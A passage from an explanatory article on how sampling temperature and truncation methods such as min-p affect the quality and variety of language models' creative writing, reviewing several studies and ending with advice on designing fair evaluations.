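7. Now try higher temperatures, preferably on the opening alone. If the solution returns, it was only rare. If it doesn't, check whether the text stayed coherent and whether truncation removed the opening.
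8. Call a solution out of reach only for a stated budget, and only if its estimated probability is far too low for that budget. If the model finishes it reliably from a supplied opening, report that too, because the method is still there for anyone who can supply the first step.

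## Judging creative writing at different temperatures

The usual advice to raise the temperature for fiction, poetry and brainstorming is hard to test because these tasks have no verifier. Evaluators have to rate quality instead, and ratings depend on who gives them. To measure variety, they have to compare several texts written for the same prompt.

The nearest equivalent of pass@k is best-of-k, where a model writes k texts, a judge picks one, and readers rate the pick. If readers' ratings of a model's stories follow a bell curve, the best of ten stories is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. A perfect judge gains that full amount, while a judge whose scores have a correlation of r with readers' ratings gains r × 1.54 standard deviations. Suppose stories average 7 out of 10 at a lower temperature, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and 6.5 at a higher one, with a standard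 deviation of 1.

| | One story | Best of 10, perfect judge | Best of 10, r = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lower temperature | 7.00 | 7.77 | 7.38 |
| Higher temperature | 6.50 | 8.04 | 7.27 |

The higher temperature is better only if r is above about 0.65, so the best temperature for ten attempts depends on the judge, unlike with pass@10.

In *Recipes for Creativity* (Anderson, Verhoef and Zohrehvand, 2026), the choice of judge mattered more than temperature. One model invented recipes for a baking contest, a second chose which ones to build on, and four models scored the final recipes for creativity. Over repeated rounds, the choosing model's own score for the recipes rose from 4.00 to 4.71 out of 5, but the creativity score stayed at about 4.1. A chooser with 8 billion parameters led to higher creativity scores than one with 17 billion, even though the larger chooser was also one of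 the four final judges. Recipes were less original at T = 0.5, and T = 1.5 didn't significantly improve any score. No people rated the recipes, so the results may not match human taste.

### Measuring variety without rewarding noise

Karouzos and colleagues measured the variety of Olmo 3's texts by the average distance between their embeddings. Variety can also be measured by grouping texts that mean the same thing and calculating the entropy of the groups. *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks* (Tan, Choy and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to ten possible continuations at each step of a text.

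This entropy rose with temperature across the models tested. When people judged which model had the broader ideas, it agreed with them more closely than three word-based measures did (Cohen's kappa of 0.56, compared with 0.34 to 0.37), although that check used practical problems rather than fiction. The separate quality scores came from texts built out of the most probable continuations, so they don't show how the extra variety affects quality.

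Scoring creative writing on variety alone can reward nonsense. In *Beyond Divergent Creativity*, Nakajima, Zuiderveld and Pezzelle (2026) gave models a standard psychological test that asks for ten words as different from each other as possible. No model family scored higher than nouns drawn at random from a dictionary. Temperatures of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 had no consistent effect, since scores rose with temperature in some families and fell in others.

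In a second version of the test, the words also had to relate to a cue such as "unity". At every temperature, smaller models tended to give more varied words and larger models more relevant ones, which is a good reason to report variety and relevance as separate scores.

### One prompt and 31 stories

Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2024) ran the most direct test of the usual advice in *Is Temperature the Creativity Parameter of Large Language Models?* They gave Llama 2-Chat 70B the prompt "Write a story." at seven temperatures from 0.001 to 2, limiting sampling to the 50 most likely tokens at each step. They collected five stories per temperature, except at 0.001, where the model produced only one story besides its most likely one, for a total of 31. Each of 36 readers rated five stories without knowing the temperatures, an average of nearly six ratings per story.

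Readers compared each story with the model's most likely story and rated its novelty and typicality from 1 to 5. They also rated cohesion (whether the sentences and events fit together) and coherence (how hard the story was to understand). The coherence scale ran from 1 for "very easy" to 5 for "very difficult", so a positive slope for coherence means that stories became harder to follow.

| Rating | Change per unit of temperature | Standard error |
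| --- | --- | --- |
| Novelty | +0.308 | 0.138 |
| Typicality | −0.095 | 0.118 |
| Cohesion | −0.181 | 0.112 |
| Difficulty of following the story | +0.240 | 0.122 |

The 0.308 is a slope, not a correlation coefficient. Going from T = 0 to T = 2 would raise novelty by about 0.6 points on the five-point scale and make stories about 0.5 points harder to follow. Only these two effects were statistically significant, and neither would stay significant after a correction for testing four ratings.

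The slopes suggest that temperature has only small effects on novelty and coherence. Peeperkorn and colleagues call the link with novelty weak and the link with coherence moderate, but they base those labels on a statistic that also counts differences between readers, so the slopes are a better guide. The statistic was 0.385 for novelty and almost as high, 0.339, for typicality, on which temperature had no significant effect.

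Peeperkorn and colleagues also generated 100 stories per temperature and measured how far each was from the most likely story. The distances overlapped heavily across temperatures, and raising T above 1 increased them little. Variety may still have grown, because two stories can be equally far from the most likely story and very different from each other. On a two-dimensional map, the stories did seem to spread out as temperature rose. The researchers conclude that with a higher temperature, variety appears sooner in a small sample, but the model doesn't reach a new range of stories.

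The test used one prompt and an old model, and the 50-token limit probably kept the stories readable at the highest temperatures. The results are good evidence against a large, simple effect of temperature on creativity, but they don't rule out a useful effect for other models or prompts.

### The dispute over min-p

Min-p was meant to make high temperatures safer for writing by removing tokens that are much less likely than the most likely one. Nguyen and colleagues tested this with Llama 3 70B at T = 1, 2 and 3, using a stricter and a looser truncation setting at each temperature. The prompt was "Write me a creative story?" Readers saw three short samples per condition and rated the set's quality and diversity from 1 to 10. Of 70 participants, 54 passed the attention checks. The table lists quality, then diversity, for the looser settings.

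| T | Plain sampling | Top-p = 0.9 | Min-p = 0.05 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 7.96 / 7.66 | 7.67 / 7.04 | 8.02 / 7.74 |
| 2 | 7.85 / 7.57 | 7.75 / 7.66 | 7.98 / 7.96 |
| 3 | 6.83 / 7.43 | 7.11 / 7.49 | 7.57 / 7.66 |

The paper originally reported that min-p consistently beat top-p. Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch reanalysed the data in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (June 2025) and disagreed. The original analysis had left out the scores for plain sampling, a third of the total. It had also pooled all the conditions into one test, including the stricter ones with top-p set to 0.1. That setting keeps only the most likely token whenever its probability is at least 10%, so it produces nearly identical stories. Readers gave sets of these stories diversity scores of about 2, which lowered top-p's average.

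Schaeffer and colleagues ran 12 tests on the looser settings. Min-p was significantly better in five of them, but after a correction for running 12 tests, it was significantly better only in quality at T = 3, compared with plain sampling. They concluded that min-p was indistinguishable from the other methods in almost all settings. They also found from the participants' comments that more participants preferred plain sampling than preferred min-p.

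The word "indistinguishable" is slightly too strong. Min-p had the higher average in all 12 comparisons, by 0.06 to 0.74 points, and five of the differences were significant. Chance alone would rarely produce that many if the tests were independent, but they weren't, because the same people rated the same texts.

A more serious weakness is that every reader saw the same three samples per condition. If the quality of individual samples has a standard deviation of 1 point, the standard error is 0.58 for the average of three samples and 0.82 for the difference between two conditions. The latter is larger than any of the disputed gaps, and recruiting more readers wouldn't reduce it. Nguyen and colleagues describe each diversity score as an estimate for those three samples.

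#### The second study

They responded to the criticism with a second study, which they say reinforced their findings. They switched to software that applies temperature before truncation, chose more usual values for top-p, and told readers to penalise incoherent stories. In the first study, readers had given 7 or 8 out of 10 to a passage at T = 3 that was plainly broken. Each condition now had one complete story instead of three samples. The table again gives quality followed by diversity. (The study rated plain sampling twice, with similar results, and the table gives the first set.)

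| T | Plain | Top-p = 0.9 | Min-p = 0.1 | Top-p = 0.95 | Min-p = 0.05 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 7.43 / 6.70 | 6.67 / 6.23 | 7.57 / 6.97 | 7.20 / 6.53 | 7.33 / 6.63 |
| 2 | 1.03 / 1.07 | 7.37 / 6.97 | 7.50 / 7.10 | 1.37 / 1.37 | 6.03 / 7.80 |
| 3 | 1.03 / 1.07 | 1.23 / 1.27 | 5.80 / 5.90 | 1.03 / 1.07 | 1.27 / 1.30 |

Min-p kept the text readable at temperatures where plain sampling failed. But a writer can use T = 1 instead, and no min-p setting at a higher temperature had clearly better quality than that. Schaeffer and colleagues similarly accept that the data weakly suggest a benefit at high temperatures, but note that scores there are worse overall.

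The case for a high temperature depends on one disputed diversity score. If min-p of 0.05 at T = 2 scored 7.80, it was the most diverse condition but lost some quality. Schaeffer and colleagues say the published data give 5.80, which would make it worse than T = 1 in both diversity and quality. The revised paper still has 7.80.

Even the correct figure would be a poor measure of variety, because readers who see only one of a model's stories can't judge how much its stories differ. The change of software also can't fully explain why plain sampling at T = 2 fell from nearly 8 to about 1. Plain sampling removes no tokens, so the order of temperature and truncation shouldn't affect it. Longer texts and stricter instructions may account for the fall, or the first study's software may have applied some truncation by default.

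The best result in the paper's AI-judged writing test is probably partly luck. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, min-p of 0.1 at T = 1.5 beat plain sampling at T = 1 in 56.5% of comparisons, the highest win rate among nearly 40 configurations. A second run with a different random seed won 52.9%. Each figure has a margin of error of about 3.7 points. Schaeffer and colleagues add that min-p was tested at about twice as many settings as top-p and ten times as many as plain sampling. Temperature itself made little difference between 0 and 1. Against T = 1, T = 0 won 46.6% of comparisons and T = 0.8 won 49.3%.

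### Product ideas and very short stories

Temperature has a measurable but limited effect on brainstorming. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues, 2026) asked models for new products that college students could buy for under $50. It scored diversity as one minus the average similarity between ideas, so a higher score means more varied ideas.

| Source of 100 ideas | Diversity |
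| --- | --- |
| GPT-4o, T = 0 | 0.618 |
| GPT-4o, T = 1 | 0.679 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.756 |
| Four companies' models combined | 0.763 |
| Students | 0.773 |

Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 closed about 40% of the gap between GPT-4o and the students. Above 1, the output often became nonsense. Changing the model had a larger effect than changing the temperature, and combining four models gave a score statistically indistinguishable from the students'.

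GPT-4o could produce varied ideas even at T = 0 because it wrote them in long lists, where each new idea can depend on the earlier ones. Diversity fell sharply when each idea came from a separate session. Asking for a list is therefore a better first step toward varied ideas than raising the temperature. Giving the model different personas or design constraints, such as requiring the product to fold flat into an envelope, also increased diversity.

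More varied ideas aren't necessarily better. In an earlier part of the study, GPT-4's ideas appealed more to potential buyers on average than the students' did, and were seven times as likely to be in the top 10%. The further a student's idea was from anything GPT-4 had suggested, the less people wanted to buy the product.

*CreativityPrism* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that temperature had little influence on very short stories. Two open models, Qwen-72B and OLMo-13B, were tested at several temperatures and had to write up to five sentences using three given words, such as "petrol", "diesel" and "pump". The test had only ten sets of words and one story for each. Its automatic scores measured surprise and how rarely a story repeated itself, so they couldn't detect whether a model had written ten similar stories.

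On a second test, both models scored slightly better at higher temperatures. Phrases raise the score on this test if they don't appear in a large collection of existing text. Garbled phrases don't appear there either, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean better writing. Hou and colleagues describe the same problem in one of their coding tests, where nonsensical programs would get a perfect score for novelty.

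### Base models and preference-trained models

Preference training can make a model's writing both better and more uniform. West and Potts found in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (2025) that preference-trained models favoured pleasant writing over originality. Base models did better on tasks that call for unpredictable output, including creative writing.

*Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (Shypula et al., 2025) reached a more favourable conclusion about preference training because it counted variety only among outputs that met a quality threshold. Preference-trained models used less varied wording and sentence structure, but they produced more usable variety overall because more of their outputs met the threshold. For example, a base model that writes ten different stories, only two of them readable, gives a reader less choice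 than a preference-trained model that writes nine readable stories with four different plots among them.

These results are compatible. A writer who reads hundreds of drafts to find an unusual one may prefer the base model, while someone who wants five good suggestions will probably do better with the trained model. But Shypula and colleagues used tasks that a computer could score, so their result may not hold for fiction.

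Raising the temperature doesn't close the gap between base models and preference-trained ones. Suppose a base model chooses evenly among 50 names for a character, and preference training raises the share of one name, Amelia, to 90%. The other 49 names split the remaining 10% evenly, making Amelia 441 times as likely as any one of them. Amelia's share falls to 54% at T = 1.5 and to 30% at T = 2, which is still 15 times its share in the base model. Higher temperatures also damage the rest of the story, as they did in the doctor stories that Slocum and colleagues generated.

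Combining the two models is more promising. *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (November 2025) describes a method that chooses between the base model and its trained version at each token, based on how uncertain the next token is and what role it plays in the text. The base model can then add variety where many continuations would work, while the trained model keeps the rest of the text coherent. The best version improved a joint measure of diversity and quality by 21.3%, and human ratings also improved. The method requires access to both models' token probabilities, which users of hosted models rarely have.

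### How to run a fair test

1. Use many prompts, with several texts per prompt at each temperature, and take the texts as they come. Twenty prompts with ten texts each would be far more informative than three texts with hundreds of readers.
2. Fix the other settings, as in any temperature sweep. Record whether the software applies temperature before or after truncation, and check for truncation that is on by default.
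3. If the test compares truncation rules, try the same number of settings for each. Choose the best settings on one group of prompts and report results on another.
4. Hide the settings and shuffle the texts. The first min-p study labelled its methods A, B and C, but min-p was always C, so readers could form an opinion of it and carry that over to the next set. Its recruitment notice also asked whether "our new AI model" was better at creative writing, which may have encouraged higher scores for anything that looked new.
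5. Have several people rate the quality of each text, with a high score meaning good on every scale. Include a few deliberately garbled passages to check that readers notice them.
6. Measure variety on sets of equal size written for the same prompt. Ask readers how much the texts differ, and keep that question separate from how interesting they are. (The first min-p study's diversity scale ran from "Uninteresting" to "Diverse".) An automatic measure of meaning is a useful second check.
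7. Report quality and variety separately at every temperature, along with the variety among texts that readers considered good enough to use. When calculating uncertainty, resample whole prompts.
8. If a judge will pick the best of several texts in practice, test that too, but have different people rate the winners. Otherwise, the score will partly measure how well the texts suit that particular judge.
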